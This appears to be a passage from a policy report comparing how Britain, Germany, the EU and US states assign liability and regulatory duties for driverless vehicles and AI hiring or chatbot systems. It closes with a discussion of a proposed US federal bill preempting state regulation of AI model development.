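The third party, the technical supervisor, must be a natural person who can intervene in an emergency, according to the law firm Luther. The supervisor does not steer the vehicle or watch it for the whole trip. If a delivery van blocks the lane, the vehicle may propose crossing a solid line to get past, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also shut down the driving system and must contact the passengers if the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop.

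The supervisor's job is easier than McGee's, because the vehicle signals when it needs help and can wait for a response. But the supervisor has to judge a street from a distance, perhaps without having watched it until then. The driving system must be able to stop safely on its own, because otherwise a lost connection would leave nobody in control.

Bitkom, a German technology industry association, finds some of the duties impractical. One rule requires a vehicle to leave the roadway immediately after bringing itself to a safe stop. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom asked for a workable reading of this rule, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. Industry has an interest in lighter duties, but a driverless taxi may have to wait for someone to come and move it.

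### The same injury in Germany

If a driverless German taxi speeds and hits the cyclist, the keeper is liable unless an extraordinary outside event caused the crash. The cyclist doesn't have to prove fault or show whether software or a person was driving, and the keeper's insurer pays. German law already held keepers strictly liable for ordinary cars, so legislators did not need to create a rule like Britain's. Their main change was to double the limit on this liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident when automated driving is involved.

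The cyclist could also sue the technical supervisor for a careless decision, such as approving a maneuver into a cycle lane without checking it. The keeper must buy insurance that covers the supervisor too.

The insurer may again want to recover its payout from the manufacturer. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), concludes that the keeper's liability leaves no gap in the protection of victims, but that the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers still needs to be clarified. A revised EU directive should make recovery easier because it expressly treats software as a product. Member countries have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law.

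Abraham and Rabin propose that manufacturers finance compensation directly. In Britain and Germany, a manufacturer contributes only if it is the vehicle's keeper or policyholder, or if the insurer wins a claim against it.

### Shared faults and failed companies

Several companies may contribute to one mistake. Suppose the taxi was speeding because its software misread a faded sign and the operator had neglected a required map update. Under the British act, the regulator could penalize the entity for the speeding, because the operator did not wholly cause it, and penalize the operator for breaking its licensing rules. The regulator could do this without working out each company's share of the blame, but the insurer would still need to work that out to recover its money, and might have to investigate companies that supplied the map or the camera.

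A company may also go out of business while its cars are still on the road. Britain requires each authorized vehicle to have a responsible entity at all times, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a backup procedure for withdrawing authorization if that entity no longer exists. This stops the car from driving itself without anyone responsible for its software, but the owner loses a feature that may have cost thousands of pounds. The act protects owners from prosecution if they could not reasonably have known about the withdrawal.

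If the manufacturer went bankrupt, a cyclist whom the car had already injured could still collect from the insurer, but the insurer would have little chance of recovering anything from the manufacturer. In Germany, the keeper would also remain liable but might have nobody to repair the software.

### The rules and pilots in December 2026

Britain's 2018 insurance rule is in force, but the only major part of the 2024 act in force is Part 5, on permits for automated passenger services, which took effect on May 15, 2026. The rules on authorization, operator licensing and the user-in-charge's immunity are not yet in force, so anyone behind the wheel of a British car today is still its driver. The government still has to write much of the detail of those rules in regulations.

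A temporary pilot scheme lets companies apply to run driverless services before then. They need approval for the vehicle, a place on the 2018 act's list and, for taxi-like services, a permit. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) reports that officials review a safety case and test the driving system on roads, on tracks and in simulation. Operators must report collisions and traffic infractions within 24 hours, then send a fuller report within 30 days.

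The pilot scheme has no authorised self-driving entity to penalize. Government guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), tells authorities to send camera-based penalty notices to the vehicle's registered keeper, usually the company running the pilot. Under the guidance, investigators determine liability for other incidents case by case.

Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, with a licensed driver in every car. The driver remains legally responsible even while the software drives, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). At the time, no company in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. The cars still carried drivers on November 1, according to *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026).

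London's authorities and the national government also disagree over who should control the permits. The government issues them, but it needs the consent of Transport for London, which licenses the city's ordinary taxis. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommended letting Transport for London issue the permits instead. The committee's members doubted that safety results from American cities would apply in London.

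Germany's rules have been complete since 2022, yet few vehicles operate under them. According to the Bundestag's researchers, Mercedes-Benz and BMW both won approval for Level 3 cars but announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering the feature because of high costs and low demand. Level 4 tests are under way in many cities. In November, Uber and the developer Momenta were offering free rides in Munich with a safety worker aboard (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Autonomes Fahren in München*, 2026). The Bundestag's researchers found that industry blamed the slow rollout mainly on the lack of common international rules, much as American companies complain about differing state laws.

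### Comparison with American practice

| Function | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving safety before use | Company satisfies the national government; pilots already require a safety case | Manufacturer satisfies the federal authority; a second authority approves the area | Manufacturer certifies equipment; no federal driving test; some states require permits |
| Answering for how the vehicle drives | Authorised self-driving entity, from 2027; operator for its own failures | Manufacturer, keeper and supervisor, each for their own duties | Depends on the state: the system, its owner or whoever switched it on |
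| Reporting incidents | Pilot operator, within 24 hours | Keeper records accidents and near misses, and gives authorities the data on request | Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA; some states require more |
| Paying an injured person first | Insurer of a listed vehicle | Keeper, through an insurer | Usually whoever the victim can prove liable, or that party's insurer |

The last row shows the biggest practical difference for an injured person. An American cyclist may have to choose between a negligence claim and a product liability claim before knowing what went wrong, while a British or German cyclist can start with the insurer. An American state could adopt a similar rule without waiting for Congress, since states already regulate insurance.

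Britain's authorised self-driving entity would be harder to copy in the United States, because no single American agency has all the powers of the British regulator, which can approve a vehicle's driving, fine the company for a traffic infraction and withdraw the approval. A state could still require a company to accept responsibility as a condition of its permit, as Michigan does for some fleets.

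American regulators have far more experience with driverless cars, and Waymo's failures have tested recalls and state permits. Britain has not yet penalized any entity under its 2024 act, so nobody knows how readily its regulator would suspend a popular service after a few traffic infractions.

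## How AI laws divide duties between developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that build AI systems and the organizations that use them. Colorado has passed a similar but narrower law, and Idaho's chatbot law puts every duty on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. Most of these rules have not yet taken effect. Colorado's start in January 2027, Idaho's in July 2027, and the EU's main rules for high-risk systems in December 2027.

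Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a software company, which uses it to build a tool that scores job applications. An employer uses the tool to reject everyone below a cut-off. The tool marks down gaps in work history, so it rejects a disproportionate number of women who took time off to raise children. One of these women wants to know who is responsible for her rejection.

### Roles in the EU AI Act

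The act calls a developer a "provider". Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. In the hiring example, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software company is the provider of an AI system, and the employer is the deployer.

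The model developer has to document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks it could create. But these duties do not specifically require the developer to check whether the model scores job applicants fairly, because the developer is not selling a hiring tool.

The software company has the most duties because the act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. Daniel Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organization, summarizes the main requirements. The company must identify and reduce risks throughout the tool's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also use relevant and representative training and test data, document the tool's accuracy,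 including for particular groups of people, and build in automatic logging.

Before selling the tool, the software company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the requirements. For a hiring tool, the company does this assessment itself, much as an American car manufacturer certifies its own vehicles. Afterwards it must monitor the tool and report serious incidents to national authorities. The act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the company might have to report discriminatory rejections even if nobody was physically hurt.

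Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, and make sure any data it supplies suits the tool's purpose. It must tell applicants it is using the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the software company and the authorities.

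According to RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the provider must build in the means of human oversight, and the deployer must assign people with the competence, training and authority to use them. A recruiter who has approved hundreds of sensible scores may stop looking closely, as many drivers do with partial automation. Even then, the employer might be able to show that it had appointed a qualified person.

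The EU's AI Act covers both the hiring tool's design and the employer's use of it, whereas American vehicle law leaves the rules on use to a different level of government from the one that regulates design.

### How a deployer can become a provider

The employer can take on the provider's duties by changing the tool or how it presents it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out when this happens:

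- **Rebranding:** a company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification:** a company changes a high-risk system in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.
- **Change of purpose:** a company turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is, for example by making a general chat assistant screen job applicants.

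The software company in the example is a provider from the start because it built a new system on a licensed model. If it had instead licensed a finished chat assistant and adapted it to rank applicants, the change of purpose would have made it a provider, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026).

Schnurr also imagines a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's human resources department later uses the tool to judge employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. These changes would probably count as a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

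Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off using a setting the vendor supplied. Lowering the cut-off involves no new code or training data, but it changes who gets an interview. Much depends on what the vendor foresaw in its original assessment. If it covered different cut-offs, the retailer could choose among them without becoming the provider. Vendors therefore have some control over when their customers take on a provider's duties.

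It is also unclear whether a general chat assistant's purpose changes when an employer gives it to all staff and someone in human resources asks it to compare two candidates' experience. If so, many ordinary employers would have to carry out conformity assessments of software they did not build. Otherwise, the assistant could influence hiring without anyone having tested it for that use.

When a new provider takes over, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help its successor. In 2026 legislators specified that this help can include supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives companies that sell general-purpose systems a good reason to include that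 restriction in their terms of use.

A company that retrains a model may also become a model provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold for this of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. A software company that adjusts a large model to read résumés is unlikely to come close to that amount.

### The postponed EU dates

The rules on hiring tools were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They explained that delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

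The compliance deadline for high-risk AI systems used in fields such as employment and education is now December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The deadline is August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A hiring tool on the market before its deadline gets a grace period, which ends if its design changes significantly.

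The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which already apply. The model developer must therefore meet its duties under the act now, while the software company and the employer have about another year to meet the high-risk requirements.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first American law to impose broad duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It required both to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions such as hiring. It also required risk assessments and notices to the state attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

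The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to June 30. It also drew a federal legal challenge and strong criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new law covers decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, so courts have had no hiring decisions to judge under it yet. Because it drops many of the earlier duties, the challenge to the 2024 act may not answer questions about it.

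The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mostly requires disclosure. A company that supplies hiring software must tell the employer what the tool is for, what its known limitations are, what kinds of data it was trained on, and how to monitor it. It must also notify the employer of important updates. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what part the tool played.

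The rejected applicant can then ask the employer how to correct errors in her personal data. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can learn that software scored her and which company made it. But the act does not require either company to test the tool for discrimination before the employer uses it.

The model developer would probably have no duties under the Colorado act unless it had designed or marketed its model for decisions such as hiring. A company that makes a component is not a developer under the act if someone builds the component into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. This could discourage a model developer from asking what its customers are building.

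| Party | EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model; inform companies that build on it | Usually none, unless it aimed the model at decisions such as hiring |
| Software company | Manage risks; test, document and monitor the tool; report serious incidents | Inform the employer about uses, limitations and updates |
| Employer | Follow instructions; assign people to oversee the tool; report problems | Notify applicants; explain rejections; offer human review where commercially reasonable |

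Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before suing. The applicant can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws. A court would then divide fault between the employer and the software company, much as the *Benavides* jury divided it between McGee and Tesla.

The software company would be liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the company intended, marketed or agreed to. If the company sold the tool for hiring and the employer used it to choose whom to lay off, the employer would be responsible for any discrimination. This gives the company a reason to define the tool's uses narrowly.

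### Idaho's chatbot law

The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) places duties on the operator, who makes a chatbot available to the public, but has no equivalent of Colorado's duties on developers. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. For children, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual material or simulating emotional dependence.

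The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), as codified, allows only the attorney general to seek penalties. These are $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if those are greater. The act creates no liability for a model's developer when a third party's chatbot violates it. A developer that runs its own chatbot is an operator, so it is not protected. The protection also applies only to this act, so it would not stop a family from bringing an ordinary product liability claim against the developer.

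The commentary *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that operators can meet these duties without changing the model, by adding disclosures, filtering the chatbot's output, adjusting its instructions, and directing users to crisis services. This is clearly true of disclosures but less certain for emotional dependence, which may build up over a long conversation in which no single message would trigger a filter.

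Idaho's law does not cover the hiring tool, because it exempts products designed and marketed mainly for business use. The law also exempts chatbots used only for customer service, which would include the dental clinic's AI receptionist. Colorado's act would not cover the receptionist's bookings either, because it excludes routine scheduling.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* found that about three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined focused on how AI is used rather than on how models are designed. This distinction matters to proposals for federal preemption.

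### Compensation in the EU

The AI Act's duties do not themselves entitle the rejected applicant to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, provides compensation for some harms from AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove that a defect caused the harm.

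If AI software injured someone, the company that made it could be liable as its manufacturer, and so could the model's developer if the model was a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, much as it would become a provider under Article 25. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

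However, the directive would do little for the rejected applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover the loss of a chance at a job, or discrimination by itself.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims for harm caused by AI, such as discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

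The applicant can still sue the employer under discrimination law. In the EU, the employer must disprove discrimination once she has shown facts that suggest it. But she cannot tell from one rejection letter how the tool scored other women, and the software company may hold the records that show this.

### How contracts move the cost

The company that pays the applicant may be able to recover the money from another company. Suppose the employer owes her $100,000. Its contract with the software company might include an indemnity, a promise to cover such losses. If the contract also capped the software company's liability at a year's license fee of $20,000, the employer would still bear $80,000. The software company's own contract with the model developer might exclude these claims entirely.

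How much each party ends up paying may therefore depend more on its bargaining power than on whether it could have prevented the harm. A small software company is unlikely to persuade a large model developer to change its standard terms.

Colorado restricts these contracts by voiding any clause that protects a developer or deployer from paying for its own discriminatory acts in decisions made with AI. If a Colorado court found the employer 60 percent at fault for $100,000 in damages, the employer could not use an indemnity to pass its $60,000 share to the software company. The employer could still buy insurance. A developer can still have its customer cover its costs if the developer supplied the required information and the customer used the tool in a way the developer had not approved.

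In the EU, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. A software company and its supplier also cannot agree to set aside their duties under the AI Act. In Schnurr's reading, when Article 25 requires a supplier to help the provider of a high-risk AI system, the two can negotiate the form of that help but cannot waive it.

### Sharing information and fixing faults

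The division protects applicants only if the employer knows the tool's weaknesses, the companies behind it hear about its failures, and one of them can correct it. Little direct evidence shows how often this happens, partly because the main duties do not apply yet. Schnurr's two papers identify many of the practical obstacles. CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft supported the work, and they would benefit from his recommendation to limit suppliers' duties, but the obstacles he describes would exist even without that recommendation.

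Some of the information must come from the model developer. Article 25 requires the software company and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will provide. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of products and services that suppliers might provide. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament's negotiating team had also wanted penalties for breaches of these cooperation duties.

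A written agreement is difficult if the two companies have no contract, as can happen when the software company rents the model through a cloud platform and never deals with the model's developer. CERRE (2025) observes that the AI Act barely considers such platforms, although they could be pivotal for sharing information. Schnurr suggests that each company should get the information it needs from its direct supplier, which would in turn ask its own supplier. This is more practical than asking the software company to find every supplier, but any company in the chain could withhold information as a trade secret. Schnurr reports that companies building on others' AI are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk rules.

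Reports of failures have to go the other way, from the employer to the software company. The EU act requires an employer that identifies a serious incident to tell the software company immediately, but it does not similarly require suppliers to cooperate in the investigation. The model developer's help depends on what the written agreement covers. Colorado's act does not require the employer to report failures to the software company.

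The employer may also fail to notice the problem because it sees only its own applicants. The software company could compare results across many employers if it had their data. The model developer may hold other logs that companies using its model over the internet typically cannot see. Tesla similarly had information that McGee lacked.

Several parties can correct the hiring tool. The employer can change the cut-off or stop using the tool. The software company can remove employment dates before the model reads an application, rewrite the model's instructions, or switch to another model. Usually only the model developer can change the original model for all its customers. If somebody told the software company about the problem with career gaps, it could probably correct it on its own.

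A repair to one system can also cause problems in others. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one supplier updates a system that estimates the risks of surgery, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Another supplier's system uses those estimates to advise on anesthetic doses, and a third supplier's system uses them to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient after surgery. These two systems could become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. The first supplier may have planned its update properly and met its own duties, but somebody would still need to test the three systems together.

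## Proposals to give AI models to Washington and AI uses to the states

Several members of Congress want the federal government to regulate how companies develop AI models, and the states to regulate how people use them. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that would, for three years, stop states from regulating model development. Legal experts disagree about how much state law it would displace, partly because a rule about using AI can force a company to retrain a model.

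### The reasoning and its supporters

The argument for national car standards also applies to AI models, because a developer trains a model once and then sells access to it in every state. The effects of using a model are more local. When an employer in Denver uses one to reject a job applicant, Colorado has an interest in whether the rejection was fair.

In 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, drafted a statute containing an early version of the division. He objected to state rules on how developers design, train, evaluate and release models, but wanted states to keep their authority over uses. The International Center for Law & Economics favors a similar arrangement, as does the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which argues for one federal baseline.

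Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft on June 4, 2026. Two more members of each party joined them as sponsors, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Insurance Journal reported that the draft's limits on state law drew praise from technology companies and criticism from consumer groups.

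### From the 2025 moratorium to the White House framework

Congress's first serious attempt at preemption covered both AI models and their uses. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with a few exceptions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *AI Federalism* (2025) that supporters later renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to federal broadband funding. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Bullock objected that the moratorium would have eliminated nearly all targeted state regulation of AI without replacing it.

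President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking officials to draft legislation. *Zooming in on AI* (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026) lists the order among the year's federal changes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for that legislation. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and asked Congress to stop states from regulating it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning power over AI infrastructure, and control over their own agencies' use of AI. But the White House also asked Congress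 to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which could include some laws on how AI is used.

### What the House draft would bar

Section 121 of the draft would bar any state or local law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The bar would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Its reach depends on three definitions:

- **Model:** only the trained numerical parameters, or weights, and not the product built around them.
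- **Development:** what a developer does to a model before deploying it. This includes setting the aims of training, training the model or fine-tuning it (training an existing model further), and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release.
- **Deploy:** to make a model available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

State laws often use the same words differently. Under the federal draft, the model developer in the hiring example deploys its model when it licenses it to the software company. The software company then writes instructions for the model, designs the scoring screen and sets a default cut-off. Colorado would call this company a developer, but under the federal draft it does all of that work after the model developer has deployed the model.

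The difference matters because the draft preserves state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including laws on offering or using any system, product or service that contains a model. So a state could still require the software company to test its hiring tool for discrimination before selling it, as long as the law did not in effect regulate how anyone trained the model.

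The draft would also preserve generally applicable laws and common-law remedies. A person injured by an AI system could still sue the model's developer for negligence, even if the jury had to consider how the developer trained the model. It is less clear which statutes count as generally applicable. A ban on employment discrimination clearly does, because it applies whether or not the employer uses software. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) found little guidance for harder cases in past court decisions and expected the term's meaning to stay uncertain for years.

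Fine-tuning complicates the division because the draft treats anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the new version. If the software company trained its licensed model further on 100,000 old résumés, that training would count as development, and states could not specifically regulate it. If the company instead got similar scores by rewriting the model's instructions, which would not change the weights, a state could regulate the work. Which government had authority would therefore depend on an engineering choice that the applicants could not see.

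Section 121 is also unclear about a model that only its developer uses. Its definition of "deploy" does not mention a third party, so giving a model to the developer's own engineers might count as deploying it. If so, states could regulate the developer's internal use of the model. Under the draft's rules for the most capable models, by contrast, a model is deployed only when a third party can use it.

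### The federal duties offered in exchange

The draft would create federal duties for developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, these companies would have to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk. They would also have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

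These companies would also have to hire a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The auditor would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways. These include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

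The bar on state law is much broader than these duties. It applies to "any" model, including those too small to count as frontier models, and to every kind of harm. Suppose a company with $10 million in revenue trains a small image model that can produce fake sexual pictures of real people. The company would have none of the federal duties on frontier developers. A state could punish people who made the pictures and restrict services that offered them, but it could not specifically regulate how the company trained the model, so it could not require a safer one.

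### Bullock and Chilson

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety introduced so far, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption is "sweeping". Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst at the Abundance Institute, replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that the preemption is extremely narrow.

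Chilson points out that Bullock repeatedly writes about regulating "AI development", while the draft bars only laws that regulate the development of AI models. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and each model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But Chilson estimates that people build hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of AI systems a year.

Chilson is right about the wording, and it weakens some of Bullock's examples. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, but it would do so at most for the few companies under that law that train models.

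Bullock has a better argument that does not depend on the missing word. He expects courts to examine what a state law does, whatever the state calls it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law prevented states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule by writing it as a ban on sales. By the same reasoning, a state could not ban the sale of chatbots unless their developers had used a particular training method.

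Chilson agrees that courts would resist that kind of evasion, but argues that very few state laws in effect regulate model development, since most companies can comply by changing other parts of their product. He also doubts that a law aimed at AI systems would "specifically" regulate models just because some companies had to retrain a model to comply.

According to Bullock, no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which in other statutes can displace a state law that merely refers to the federal subject. He considers it broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which depends on the wording of the state law. The first court to interpret "specifically regulating" would have to decide how broad it is within that range.

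### Applying the bar to state rules

A rule that a chatbot must tell users it is not human would survive on either reading, because the company that runs the chatbot can put a notice on the screen without changing the model. Idaho's law contains a rule of this kind.

The same law's rule on emotional dependence in children is a harder case. If filters failed and a company could comply only by retraining its model, Bullock would expect a court to displace the rule for that company, while Chilson considers the question open.

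The text gives some support to each of them. Offering a chatbot to children happens after deployment, and the draft leaves activities after deployment to the states. But if that clause protected every rule about offering a model, a state could require any training method as a condition of sale, and the federal bar would have almost no effect. A court could reasonably allow a state to regulate how a chatbot behaves but not how a developer trains it. The rule on emotional dependence would then stand, even if a company had to retrain its model to comply.

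Bullock's test would also be awkward to apply. The company would have to prove that no filter could work, and that proof might become outdated as filters improved. Federal law could displace a state rule in 2027 and permit it in 2028, even if no legislature had changed the law.

The draft most clearly targets the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. These laws require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, describe new models when they release them, and report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock and Chilson agree that the draft would displace these laws. Trahan's office called them "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

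The text leaves some doubt even here. If thieves copy the weights of a model already on the market, a state could argue that its incident-reporting rule still applies because the theft happened after deployment. A developer might then have to report the same theft to several governments under different definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft changes the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident.

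Bullock and Chilson also disagree about whether the draft would displace a Texas law against developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock thinks it almost certainly would. Chilson replies that the Texas law regulates systems, and that the state's attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. His answer is more convincing for an app built on someone else's model than for a model the defendant trained for that purpose, because in the second case the state would be punishing the training itself.

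| State rule | Under Bullock's reading | Under Chilson's reading | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Chatbot rule that a company can meet only by retraining | Probably displaced | Open question | Uncertain, but stronger if the rule covers behavior and leaves the training method open |
| Frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois | Displaced | Displaced | Mostly displaced; incident reporting might survive |
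| California's duty to document training data | Displaced | Probably displaced | Probably displaced |
| Colorado's duties on makers of decision tools | Displaced | Mostly survives | Mostly survives |
| Texas's ban on systems meant to produce child abuse material | Displaced | Survives | Survives for systems built on existing models; uncertain for training |

Under 49 U.S.C. § 30103(b), a federal vehicle standard displaces a state standard only where both cover the same aspect of performance. The draft would displace state rules on developing a model even where no federal rule replaced them.

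### A survey of state bills

The International Center for Law & Economics found that about three-quarters of the state AI bills it surveyed focused on use, so it concluded that federal preemption limited to models would leave most state AI law in place.

The center added a caution that supports Bullock's argument about function. A state anti-fraud law might make model developers jointly liable for frauds that other people commit with their models. The law would nominally regulate conduct, but developers would have to change how they build their models to avoid liability. The center therefore counted such a law as a regulation of models in practice.

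A count of bills also gives each one the same weight. Illinois's audit requirement could cost a developer more than a dozen bills on election deepfakes would, and many bills never become law. The survey's main finding is still evidence against the claim that barring states from regulating models would wipe out state AI law. But the survey cannot count the laws that states would have passed during the three-year bar, and Bullock is more worried about those than about the laws already enacted.

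### Arguments for federal control of models

Although Bullock opposes the draft's preemption, he makes a strong case for federal regulation of models. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, so auditors could compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The House draft would let CAISI set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the license of a poor auditor. California's law has a similar weakness. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with it by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only in general terms.

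The federal government is also already intervening through laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. He argues that the government denied the company due process and that Congress should provide a proper procedure.

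The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that people died because driverless cars were adopted too slowly, and that Congress should not let state rules slow AI in the same way. Waymo's crash record partly supports the first claim, since it suggests that more driverless cars could have prevented some injuries.

The states are harder to blame for most of that delay. Waymo built up its service in Arizona, California and Texas without a national law, and some obstacles to driverless cars, such as the required brake pedal, were federal. Driverless cars are also an imperfect comparison for AI models. A driverless car replaces a human driver, whose crashes researchers can count, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single human record to compare it with, so nobody can say how many deaths a year's delay would cause or prevent.

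### Arguments for leaving states free to act

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress to reject any preemption of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They wrote that the House draft would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That description fits the 2025 moratorium but is too strong for the 2026 draft, which would replace the state frontier laws with similar federal duties and add licensed auditors. But the lawmakers also mentioned laws on models trained with copyrighted works or child abuse material, and the draft's duties on frontier developers cover neither subject.

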